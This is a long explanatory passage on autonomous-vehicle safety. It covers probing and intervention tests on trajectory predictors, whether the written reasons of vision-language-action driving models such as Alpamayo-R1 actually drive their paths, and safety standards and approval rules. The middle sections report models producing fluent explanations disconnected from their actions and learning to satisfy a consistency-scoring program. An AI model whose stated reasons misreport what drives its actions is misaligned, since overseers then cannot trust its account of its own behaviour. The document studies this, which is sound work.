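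The probes predicted the ego vehicle's future much more accurately than that of other vehicles. On the F1 measure, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both wrong guesses and missed cases, probes on the behaviour-cloning model scored above 0.5 for the ego vehicle and below 0.1 for other vehicles. The team also trained probes on the raw inputs, to separate what the network had computed from what a probe could already get from the inputs. For other vehicles one second ahead, probes on the network's activations scored only 0.06 higher than probes on the raw inputs.

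More training data made both driving models safer. The share of drives in which the behaviour-cloning model hit another vehicle fell from 18% with 100 scenes to 7% with 80,000. The larger datasets also helped the networks ignore distant vehicles, but the networks did not single out approaching vehicles among the nearby ones.

Better driving did not always come with forecasts that were easier to read. As the reinforcement-learning model went from 100 to 10,000 scenes, its collision rate fell from 9% to 2%, but its advantage over the raw inputs at four seconds also fell, from 0.057 to slightly below zero. The network may encode these forecasts in a form that a linear probe can't read, or it may drive well without them.

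The grid also limits what the probes can show. Each square is 12.5 metres wide, which is more than three traffic lanes, so a probe often can't distinguish a car that stays in its lane from one that cuts in.

### A late signal before collisions

The team then removed other vehicles at random from 10,000 scenes. When the ego vehicle was alone, it left the road more often and made less progress towards its destination, even though driving should be easier with less traffic. The effect was smaller in models trained on more data. Jeon and colleagues conclude that the models rely partly on spurious correlations with other vehicles, probably because the dataset contains few empty roads. Roelofs and colleagues had suspected something similar after their CausalAgents tests.

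The team tested whether the models anticipate danger by taking simulated drives that ended in a collision and comparing the probe's signal near the ego vehicle with its average over whole drives. For the behaviour-cloning model, the signal was weak and diffuse four, three and two seconds before the collision and became strong only in the last second. The reinforcement-learning model showed a similar pattern, though based on far fewer collisions. A car braking hard from 30 mph needs about 1.9 seconds to stop, so a forecast that appears one second before impact is usually too late.

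The study doesn't establish that late forecasts caused these collisions. The team examined only drives that ended in a collision, so if an early signal helps a model avoid a crash, the drives where it did so would be missing from the sample. Some of the collisions may also have been unpredictable until the last second, for example because another car suddenly changed lane. Comparing the collisions with near misses that began the same way would help separate these explanations.

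### Changing a forecast inside the network

Even a clear signal would not show that the model uses the forecast. Suppose a network stores the distance to the car ahead in one activation, $h_1$, and a pedestrian's position in another, $h_2$, and computes its braking as $0.1h_1+0\cdot h_2$. A probe can read the pedestrian's position perfectly from $h_2$, but that position has no effect on the braking. We could detect this by changing $h_2$ and running the rest of the network, since the braking would stay the same.

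Jeon and colleagues made this kind of change to their three networks. Let $g$ be the 128 numbers that represent another vehicle in an early layer, and $w_l^s$ the probe's weights for square $l$ at future time $s$. The team replaced $g$ with

$$g'=g+\frac{\alpha}{|S|}\sum_{s\in S}w_l^s,$$

where $S$ is the set of future times and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the change. This pushes the network's representation towards a forecast that the vehicle will be in square $l$. The team then ran the later layers and used a second probe to read the ego vehicle's plan.

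The adaptiveness tests moved another vehicle's forecast into conflict with the ego vehicle's plan and checked whether the plan adapted. The recovery tests replaced a wrong forecast with the correct one and checked whether the plan improved. The table shows how often the decoded plan changed as it should.

| Model | Adaptiveness | Recovery | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 28 of 43 | 8 of 16 | 36 of 59 |
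| Reinforcement learning | 32 of 53 | 5 of 5 | 37 of 58 |
| SMART | 33 of 51 | 7 of 13 | 40 of 64 |

This is better evidence than probing alone that forecasts of other vehicles influence the ego vehicle's plan. But the reinforcement-learning model's perfect recovery result is based on only five cases, and a model with a true success rate of 55% would succeed in all five about 5% of the time. The behaviour-cloning model's plan changed in 20 of 23 cases that called for a different route, but in only 4 of 15 that called for more speed.

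The results also lack a baseline. In a few examples, pushing the forecast towards a random square left the plan unchanged or made it erratic, but the team doesn't report how often random pushes appeared to succeed. Without that rate, it is hard to judge how much of the 61% to 64% reflects the content of the forecast.

The experiment's largest limitation is that the ego vehicle did not drive with the altered forecasts, so the results don't show that correcting a forecast prevents a collision. A probe can decode a safer plan from the activations even if the network's output layer still produces the same steering and braking. The team could have tested whether the correction prevents collisions by applying it at every step of a simulated drive and counting them.

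### Models that write their reasons

Some newer end-to-end models, called vision-language-action models, take in camera images and generate a sentence about the scene before they output a path. Their written reasons offer the transparency that Dai and colleagues hope for, because anyone can read them, whereas interpreting a probe or a sparse autoencoder requires a specialist.

NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) is the most detailed public account of how a developer trains such a model. The model outputs a path for the ego vehicle only. Its only visible forecasts of other road users are therefore phrases in its text, such as a remark that an SUV is going straight.

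NVIDIA built a dataset of 700,000 video segments with written reasons. Earlier datasets often contained vague advice to be careful, or explained an action by something that happened only afterwards. NVIDIA tried to prevent both problems with a fixed procedure:

1. Select clips in which the car makes a clear decision, and mark a moment about half a second before its behaviour changes.
2. List the things that could have influenced the decision, using only the two seconds of video before that moment.
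3. Watch the next six seconds and choose at most one decision about speed and one about steering, from lists of seven and eight options.
4. Write a short explanation that connects the decision to its causes.

People labelled or checked about a tenth of the data, and models such as GPT-5 labelled the rest. NVIDIA also used GPT-5 to grade the labels, and its grades agreed with human grades 92% of the time. GPT-5 scored the structured explanations more than twice as high for cause and effect as free-form ones. However, it may miss mistakes in the labels that it would also make itself.

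This procedure produces good descriptions of why a driver might have acted a certain way. But the annotators didn't ask the drivers, and they wrote the explanations before the network learned to drive from them. A model trained on this data learns to write what an observer would say about a manoeuvre, which may differ from what determines the model's own path.

### Rewarding agreement between reason and path

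In Alpamayo-R1, a language model first writes the reason. A second network then generates the path, using the language model's internal state for the images, the car's past motion and the text. The path can therefore depend on the reason, but the design doesn't ensure that it does.

NVIDIA used reinforcement learning with three rewards to strengthen the connection between the written reason and the path. For the first, another AI model graded the reason from 0 to 5 against a reference. The second measured whether the reason and the path were consistent. A program converted the path into simple actions such as "gentle decelerate" or "steer left", worked out the intended action from the text, and gave 1 point if they matched in both speed and steering and 0 otherwise. The third penalised unsafe paths.

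The table shows how each reward affects a small version of the model. Path error is the average distance from the human driver's path, and a close encounter means the car comes too near another road user.

| Training | Grade for reasons | Consistency | Path error | Close encounters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 3.1 | 0.62 | 2.12 m | 6.9% |
| Reward for reasons | 4.5 | 0.53 | 2.19 m | 5.8% |
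| Rewards for reasons and consistency | 4.5 | 0.85 | 1.92 m | 6.2% |
| All three rewards | 4.4 | 0.83 | 1.94 m | 3.7% |

When NVIDIA rewarded the model only for the quality of its reasons, the grade for those reasons rose by 45%, but they matched the path less often than before. A reviewer who read only the text would have thought the model had improved. NVIDIA warns that this kind of training can produce fluent explanations that are disconnected from the car's actions.

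The consistency reward fixed much of the mismatch, but a score of 0.85 doesn't mean that 85% of the explanations are faithful. The program checks only the stated action, not the stated cause. If the model writes that it is slowing for a pedestrian but actually slows because of a speed bump, the explanation is still scored as consistent. The text and the path can also agree because the model derives both from the same images, without either depending on the other. And because NVIDIA trained the model on this score, a high value partly shows that the model learned to satisfy the program's rules.

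Learning to write reasons seemed to improve driving. On difficult recorded scenes, a model trained only on paths had a minADE of 0.994 metres, compared with 0.868 for one that also learned to write reasons. But a model that learned simple action labels without reasons reached 0.928 metres, so about half of the gain may have come from naming the action. In 75 simulated scenarios with replayed traffic, the share where the car left the road fell from 17% to 11%. Close encounters differed by about one scenario (4% against 3%).

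NVIDIA also used the model to drive a test car on city streets without human intervention, but doesn't report how far it drove. Writing the reason took 70 of the 99 milliseconds the model needed for each plan.

Better driving doesn't show that the explanations are faithful either. Training on reasons could improve the network's internal representation of the scene, as forecasts do when developers use them only as auxiliary supervision. The path could then improve even if the text the model generates while driving had no effect on it.

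### Editing the reason

A more direct test is to change the text and leave everything else the same. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) did this with four models in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*. They deleted the model's reason, replaced its decision with one from another scene, had a language model rewrite it as a different decision, or negated it. For example, "nudge left" around a truck became "nudge right".

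Any change of wording might move the path slightly, so the team also reworded each reason without changing its meaning and subtracted the effect of the rewording. For scale, they measured how far the path moved when they blanked the cameras. The table gives the average change in the path, in metres.

| Model | Reason deleted | Decision from another scene | Decision rewritten | Decision negated | Cameras blanked |
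|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 0.67 | 0.11 | 0.26 | 0.04 | 2.58 |
| ORION | 0.18 | 0.02 | −0.02 | 0.11 | 2.41 |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 0.22 | 0.07 | 0.48 | 0.10 | 3.24 |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | 0.01 | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 3.28 |

ORION's figures come from a different dataset than the other three. For AutoVLA and ORION, deleting the reason had a larger effect than changing its meaning. These models apparently need some text in that position but depend little on its content. If so, a sentence about a pedestrian is a poor explanation of the model's path, even if there is a pedestrian.

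Alpamayo-1.5 responded consistently to the meaning of the reason. Manalu and colleagues say that the version of Alpamayo-R1 they tested was trained without reinforcement learning and that Alpamayo-1.5 was trained with it. If NVIDIA used a consistency reward again, the comparison suggests that the reward helped connect the path to the text. A false reason can apparently mislead Alpamayo-1.5, but the model usually planned much the same path when the reason was deleted.

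Manalu and colleagues call the connection weak because even the strongest change to a reason's meaning had only 19% of the effect of blanking the cameras. This comparison is somewhat harsh, because blanking the cameras removes nearly all the model's information about the scene, and small differences in a path can matter. For example, rewriting Alpamayo-1.5's decision moved the end of its path by about 2 metres, enough to hit a parked truck instead of passing it.

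A stronger response may not be better, either. If the cameras show a pedestrian and somebody inserts the sentence "the road is clear", a safe model should ignore it. But a model that ignores its text whenever the images contradict it may also ignore its own mistaken explanations, which are the ones an investigator most needs to be faithful.

In *CausalDriveBench*, Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026) gave Alpamayo-1.5 contradictory reasons, and its path did not change at all. They tried this on only one scene, so the result shows that the model can ignore its text but not how often it does. The averages from Manalu and colleagues are a better guide because they cover 349 driving events.

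Chembu and colleagues also asked 13 models causal questions, such as whether the car would still have moved off if the light had been red. Models that answered better were not clearly better at planning paths. The correlation between correct answers and path error was −0.1, but with only 13 models, the true value could plausibly lie anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.5, so this is weak evidence that the two abilities are unrelated.

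### Saying left and going right

Manalu and colleagues also compared the models' unedited reasons with the paths that accompanied them. In scenes where the reason included a move to the left or right, AutoVLA's path ended on the stated side in 66 of 74. Alpamayo-R1's path did so in 59 of 121 and Alpamayo-1.5's in 71 of 155, both no better than chance.

The test may be unfair to the Alpamayo models. NVIDIA's labels include a "nudge", a small sideways movement after which the car returns to its original position in the lane. A car that nudges right around a truck on a road that curves left will finish to the left of where it started. The test would count this as a contradiction, although the car did what the text described. Measuring the car's position relative to its lane as it passes the obstacle would be fairer.

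In another experiment, the team edited the camera images to erase the object a model had cited, then ran the model again. In every case they examined, the new text no longer mentioned the object. This suggests that the models' descriptions of the scene depend on what the cameras show. But the new path didn't always match the new text. In one scene, Alpamayo-1.5 changed its explanation after the edit but planned almost the same path. Manalu and colleagues don't report how often this happened.

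### Putting the explanation on the way to the output

Some model designs make a faithful written explanation impossible. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026) points out that some models generate both the text and the path from shared visual features, without using the text to produce the path, so the text can only describe the action after the fact. Manalu and colleagues excluded the model OmniDrive from their study because its planner doesn't receive the reasoning.

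The opposite approach makes the output depend on the explanation. Karuppasamy, Gangisetty and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safer and Understandable Driver Intention Prediction*, built a model that predicts a human driver's next manoeuvre from video of the road and of where the driver is looking. The model first scores 17 fixed explanations, such as "nearing an intersection and traffic light is green". It then uses a weighted sum of those scores to choose among seven manoeuvres. An engineer can read the weights and calculate exactly how the prediction would change if one explanation's score were lower.

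This guarantees that the scores matter, but not that each score measures what its label describes. A network might raise the score for a green light whenever the car ahead moves off, because the two usually happen together. The list of 17 explanations is also fixed, so it can't describe situations that aren't on it, such as a pickup being towed backwards. Some listed explanations are rare, and the one about the green light appears only 15 times in the dataset.

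### A debugging aid

Written reasons are useful to engineers even when they aren't fully faithful. If a car drives into a construction zone and the text describes an ordinary road, an engineer would first check whether the model recognised the barriers. NVIDIA shows a case like this from its model before reinforcement learning. A company can also search the written reasons for millions of recorded drives for words such as "bus" or "tow truck", which is much easier than searching activations. An engineer can then test the suspected cause by erasing the object or changing the forecast, so a wrong explanation wastes some time but does little harm.

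NVIDIA also suggests using written reasons to monitor the car while it drives. A program could raise an alarm when the text and the path disagree. Such a monitor would need to raise few false alarms. If it used the same test as Manalu and colleagues, it would have raised an alarm in 84 of the 155 scenes where Alpamayo-1.5's text included a direction. The monitor would also miss every case in which the text and the path were wrong in the same way.

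A sensible explanation adds little evidence of safety beyond the sensible path it accompanies. A company that wanted to rely on explanations in a release decision would have to show how often the path changes when the stated cause changes, measured on the version it plans to release. It would especially need those results for unusual scenes, since a model's path may depend on its explanation in everyday traffic but not elsewhere.

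A written explanation can show that a forecast is wrong without showing why. If the Cruise car that hit a bus in 2023 had output "following the bus as it pulls away", an engineer could have recognised at once that the forecast was wrong, but not that it came from the hidden front section of the bus.

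## What standards and regulators ask for before approval

Test results can justify putting a driverless car on the road only as part of an argument that the car is safe enough. Technical standards describe how to build this argument, and the law determines who must accept it before the public rides in the car. In the US, federal law doesn't require the company to get outside approval of the argument.

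### Known and unknown hazards

The car industry's older safety standard, ISO 26262, covers malfunctions such as a failed sensor. A neural network that makes a wrong forecast usually has not malfunctioned, because it computed what its parameters specify. ISO 21448 (2022), known as SOTIF for "safety of the intended functionality", covers systems that work as designed but are not good enough for the situation. It divides scenarios into four groups, and developers try to shrink the two unsafe ones.

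| | Safe | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Tests confirm that the system copes | Developers change the system or restrict its use |
| Unknown | Nobody has examined these, but they cause no harm | Developers search for these and estimate how likely the remaining ones are |

Suppose a car parked at the kerb makes a U-turn across the ego vehicle's path. An analysis under ISO 21448 could trace the hazard like this:

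1. The training data contain few U-turns from the kerb, so the predictor gives this one a probability of 1%.
2. The parked car pulls out as the ego vehicle approaches at 30 mph.
3. The planner ignores modes below 5%, so the ego vehicle keeps its speed.
4. When the forecast finally changes, the other car is 15 metres ahead and blocks the lane. After a half-second delay, the ego vehicle brakes hard but still hits it at about 18 mph.

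This scenario is unknown and unsafe until an engineer thinks of it or a car encounters it. Developers could then add U-turns to the training data or lower the planner's 5% threshold. If tests show the remaining risk is acceptable, the scenario becomes known and safe. A later release can make it unsafe again, as a change to Waymo's prediction method did for stopped school buses.

Unknown unsafe scenarios are the hardest to deal with. A developer has to argue that few of them remain, but the standard doesn't set a numerical limit. Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) point out in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* that each organisation decides how to collect its evidence and how to argue that it is sufficient.

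### What UL 4600 and ISO/PAS 8800 add

UL 4600, first published in 2020, requires the developer to write a safety case. The safety case starts with a claim, such as "this car is acceptably safe in Phoenix", and divides it into smaller claims, each with an argument and evidence. *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (Shinde, Hajieghrary and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard as non-prescriptive. UL 4600 lists topics the safety case has to address, including prediction, and requires an independent assessment, but it does not set a driving test for the car to pass.

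UL 4600 also calls for safety performance indicators, measurements that show whether a claim still holds once the car is in service. For a predictor, an engineer could collect all the forecasts that gave a road user less than a 1% chance of entering the ego vehicle's path. If the road user entered it in more than 1% of these cases, the predictor's probabilities would be too low, even if no crash occurred.

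ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) applies similar reasoning to the neural network. Engineers derive its safety requirements from those for the car, justify the choice of training data, test the network against those requirements, and monitor it in use.

None of the three documents sets a numerical requirement for prediction, such as a maximum minADE. This is sensible because benchmark accuracy is a poor guide to driving performance, but it leaves companies to choose the thresholds for their own predictors. The documents also don't require a network to produce explanations for its forecasts, though ISO/PAS 8800 treats explainability as a property that can support a safety argument.

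Another standard, IEEE 2846, deals more directly with other road users. According to Shinde and colleagues, it formalises the assumptions a driving system makes about their reasonably foreseeable behaviour. A planner could use these assumptions to prepare for behaviour beyond the predictor's most likely modes, but somebody still has to decide what is reasonably foreseeable.

### SMIRK, a complete published example

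Companies rarely publish their safety cases in full, but Borg and colleagues published a complete one for a single neural network. The network is part of SMIRK, a demonstration system that brakes for pedestrians on simulated country roads. When SMIRK's radar detects an object on a collision course, the network checks the camera image for a pedestrian. If it finds one, the car brakes at full force.

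The team followed AMLAS, a method from the University of York that has six stages and produces 34 pieces of evidence. In a workshop, they identified two hazards: missing a pedestrian and braking for something that isn't one. They then wrote requirements for the network that apply when a collision is less than four seconds away:

- It identifies pedestrians within 80 metres with 93% accuracy.
- It misses at most 7% of pedestrians within 50 metres.
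- It produces false alarms in at most 0.1% of images.
- In 99% of sequences of five images, it misses a pedestrian within 80 metres in at most one image.
- It locates pedestrians to within 50 centimetres.
- It processes at least ten images a second.

Other evidence covers data selection, training and testing. The tests include checks on images held out from training and runs of the complete braking system. Reviewers from automotive research and development formally inspected the requirements and the plan for the data.

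The sequence requirement is stricter than it looks, because if the network missed 7% of images and the misses were independent of each other, about 4% of sequences would contain two or more misses, four times the permitted share. A predictor needs a similar requirement for how steady its forecasts are.

The thresholds are harder to justify. Borg and colleagues took the 93% from an example in the AMLAS guidance and adapted the performance requirements from an earlier study of pedestrian crossings. A reader can check whether the network meets these thresholds, but the results do not directly show how many pedestrians the car would hit.

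The SMIRK team gave interpretability only medium priority, and their network does not explain its outputs. They still consider the evidence for the network sufficient, so AMLAS evidently allows a safety case without explanations of individual decisions.

### What a predictor's safety case would need

SMIRK's requirements are easy to score because each image either contains a pedestrian or doesn't. A trajectory predictor outputs several possible futures, called modes, and only one can come true, so a requirement could apply to the whole set of modes. For example, it could be that in 99% of cases where a road user enters the ego vehicle's path, at least one mode with a probability of 5% or more shows this two seconds in advance.

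A predictor that always expected everyone to cut in would meet this requirement, so the safety case would also need to limit false alarms and check the predicted probabilities. By the $3/r$ rule, the company would need about 300 such cases without a miss to show that the predictor misses fewer than 1% of them. To make the claim separately for cyclists, lorries and pedestrians, it would need about 300 cases of each.

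The predictor also influences the traffic it forecasts. SMIRK's test images stay valid if engineers change how hard the car brakes, but because of the dynamics gap, a predictor's results with one planner may not apply to another. The company would therefore need to repeat closed-loop tests with reactive traffic after changing the predictor or the planner.

SMIRK's treatment of unfamiliar inputs would not work for a predictor either. A separate check, which the team calls a safety cage, rejects images that don't resemble the training data, so the car doesn't brake automatically. This is tolerable because a human driver can still brake, which is why the team rated a missed pedestrian as highly controllable. Shinde and colleagues point out that such ratings cannot apply directly to a car without a driver. A driverless car also can't ignore a strange vehicle just because it doesn't resemble the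 predictor's training data. It would be safer to slow down and keep clear of everywhere that vehicle could physically go.

### Who examines the evidence

The legal routes differ mainly in whether an official examines the evidence before the cars carry passengers. None requires separate approval of the trajectory predictor.

| Route | Who examines the evidence before public use | How it covers prediction |
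|---|---|---|
| US federal law | The company itself | No specific requirement |
| California | Two state agencies review permit applications | As part of the whole car |
| EU type approval | A national authority or its technical service | As part of decision-making and driving tests |
| UN Regulation 185 | The approval authority of a participating country | As part of the whole driving system |
| UK Automated Vehicles Act | The government, before authorising a vehicle | As part of the whole car |

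In the US, manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards, which cover equipment such as brakes and lights rather than how software drives. NHTSA mostly acts after deployment, through mandatory crash reports, investigations and recalls. This may change, as Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* reported in July 2026 that the Trump administration was developing requirements for how autonomous vehicles behave on the road. NHTSA is also updating its voluntary guidance, and its proposed topics include safety cases and testing methods. The agency will accept comments until at least July 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulation.

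The SELF DRIVE Act, a bill before Congress, would require companies to develop a safety case and make it available to regulators (Sidley, *Members of Congress Propose a New Bill to Regulate Autonomous Vehicles*, 2026). Michael Brooks of the Center for Auto Safety told a congressional hearing that the draft did not require companies to submit their safety cases routinely (Smart Cities Dive). Without routine submission, a regulator might ask for a safety case only after a crash, too late to use it to prevent that crash. In June 2026, Holland & Knight (2026) reported that the responsible House committee had passed a vehicle safety bill without any major provisions on autonomous vehicles.

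California requires a permit from its Department of Motor Vehicles before deployment, with separate permits for testing with a driver, testing without a driver, and public use. To get a permit for public use, a company must describe where its cars will operate, summarise its testing and certify that it considers the cars safe. Passenger services need a separate permit from the state's Public Utilities Commission. The Department of Motor Vehicles can restrict a permit after issuing it, as it did when it barred Waymo from freeways in November 2026.

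The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires automated vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. The government authorises vehicles, and a named company takes responsibility for how they drive. The government has planned to bring the Act fully into force in the second half of 2027. Gardner (2026), in *UN automated driving regulation*, expects the new UN rules to help bring automated vehicles to British roads.

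### European type approval

The EU has the most specific rules already in force. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426*, a national authority spot-checks the company's safety argument, tests selected functions on a track and observes the car in real traffic. The company may use simulation results as evidence if it shows that they agree with physical tests.

The regulation requires "anticipatory behaviour" towards other road users, including hidden pedestrians and vehicles cutting in, but its numerical rule for cut-ins can be met without forecasting. The car has to avoid a collision if the time to collision, measured when the other vehicle is 30 centimetres into its lane, is greater than

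$$\frac{v_{\mathrm{rel}}}{2\beta}+\rho+\frac{\tau}{2},$$

where $v_{\mathrm{rel}}$ is the closing speed, $\beta$ is a deceleration of 6 metres per second squared, $\rho$ is a delay of 0.1 seconds, and $\tau$ is the 0.3 seconds the brakes take to reach full force. At a closing speed of 60 km/h this gives 1.64 seconds, just enough for a car that starts to react only once the other vehicle is in its lane.

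The rule for pedestrians requires some prediction, though a constant-velocity forecast would be enough. A car travelling at up to 60 km/h has to avoid an unobstructed pedestrian who crosses at up to 5 km/h. With the same brakes, the car must react while the pedestrian is still about 2.3 metres from the point of impact. The regulation's example scenarios include crossing away from a crosswalk, as the woman in Tempe did.

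The company also has to list every input to the driving system and describe how each one affects the car's behaviour. Taken literally, this comes close to requiring a full explanation of the system, which no method described so far could provide for a large neural network. An authority will probably accept a much simpler description, such as "the system uses camera images to detect and avoid pedestrians".

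For the car as a whole, the regulation suggests a limit of one death per ten million hours of operation, though a company can justify another measure. Showing with 95% confidence that a car meets this limit would take about 30 million hours without a death. The EU allows companies to register at most 1,500 vehicles of one type each year, and that many vehicles would need 2.3 years of non-stop driving to reach 30 million hours. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) starts to lift this cap, but only for automated parking at up to 30 km/h. For other uses, the authority therefore has to approve a car long before driving data could confirm that it meets the suggested limit.

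### UN Regulation 185

On 24 June 2026, the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted the first international rules for fully driverless systems (Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026)). It adopted them both as UN Regulation 185, for countries that use type approval, and as Global Technical Regulation 26, which takes effect only through each country's own rulemaking. The secretary of the UN working party expects the rules to enter into force in January 2027 (CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*).

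A company must run an audited safety management system, present a safety case, show that its test environments are credible, and monitor its cars after deployment. The driving system must perform at least as well as a competent and careful human driver (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*). Japan's representative, who co-chaired the drafting group, said the rules rely on these elements more than on strict pass-or-fail tests (GlobalAutoRegs, *Automated Driving Systems*, 2026).

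This flexibility lets a company choose evidence that suits its design, but it makes approvals harder to compare. Under a proposed addition to the official guidance, companies would explain how they define a competent and careful driver, and no approach would count as better than another (GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*). The UK has also identified requirements in the regulation that have no instructions for assessing them.

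GlobalAutoRegs summarises proposals from several countries that would affect neural networks. Japan wants the working group to consider special requirements for end-to-end systems, because their lack of transparency makes accidents hard to investigate. The Netherlands proposes auditing how a company manages its AI, which would avoid special tests for AI and a new approval whenever a model changes. That would speed up improvements, but retraining can change which road users a predictor relies on, so the audit would need to confirm that the company repeats its safety tests after each retraining.

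The UK is examining whether an authority could approve a driving system separately from the vehicle. That approval would still cover the whole driving system rather than the predictor. The working group has until January 2029 to deliver its draft amendments.

### Waymo's safety case

Waymo has published its method for deciding whether to release software, but not the full safety case for any release. Waymo's *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò et al., 2023) sets the overall goal as the "absence of unreasonable risk" and groups hazards by whether they come from the car's hardware and software architecture, its driving behaviour, or the running of the service. The company then assesses both the safety argument and the quality of the evidence behind it.

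A second Waymo paper, *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (2025), describes the review of each new software release. The criteria include predicted collision risk, performance in collision-avoidance tests, and interactions with pedestrians and cyclists. Waymo presents them as independent of system design, so they do not include a separate threshold for trajectory prediction. Waymo has not published the numerical thresholds.

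The collision-avoidance tests offer one practical way to define "competent and careful". Waymo compares its system with a model of a human driver who is never impaired and always watches the conflict. In simulations of fatal crashes reconstructed from Arizona records, this model avoided 62.5% of the collisions and Waymo's system avoided 75%. The comparison is stricter than one with average drivers, but it covers few crashes, and Waymo designed both the test and the human model.

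### Whole-vehicle or component evidence

Supporters of whole-vehicle evidence can point out that only the car's behaviour can hurt anyone. Since a more accurate predictor doesn't always make a car drive better, a required accuracy score might push companies to raise the score without improving the driving. An end-to-end model may not have a separate predictor to test.

The rarer the worst failures are, the stronger the case for testing components as well as the whole car. Suppose a serious crash happens only if the predictor misses a cut-in and a separate safety layer then fails to stop the car. If each fails once in 1,000 cut-ins and the failures are independent, both fail once in a million. Confirming that rate for the whole car would take about three million cut-ins without a crash, but confirming each part's rate would take only about 3,000 without a failure.

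This saving disappears if the predictor and the safety layer tend to fail together. If both were trained on the same recordings, they might both misjudge a pickup towed backwards, and the safety layer would then offer little protection. A company can measure this by collecting cases where the predictor was wrong and counting how often the safety layer still prevented a crash. Such component evidence is most useful when whole-vehicle testing has produced too few failures to estimate their rate.
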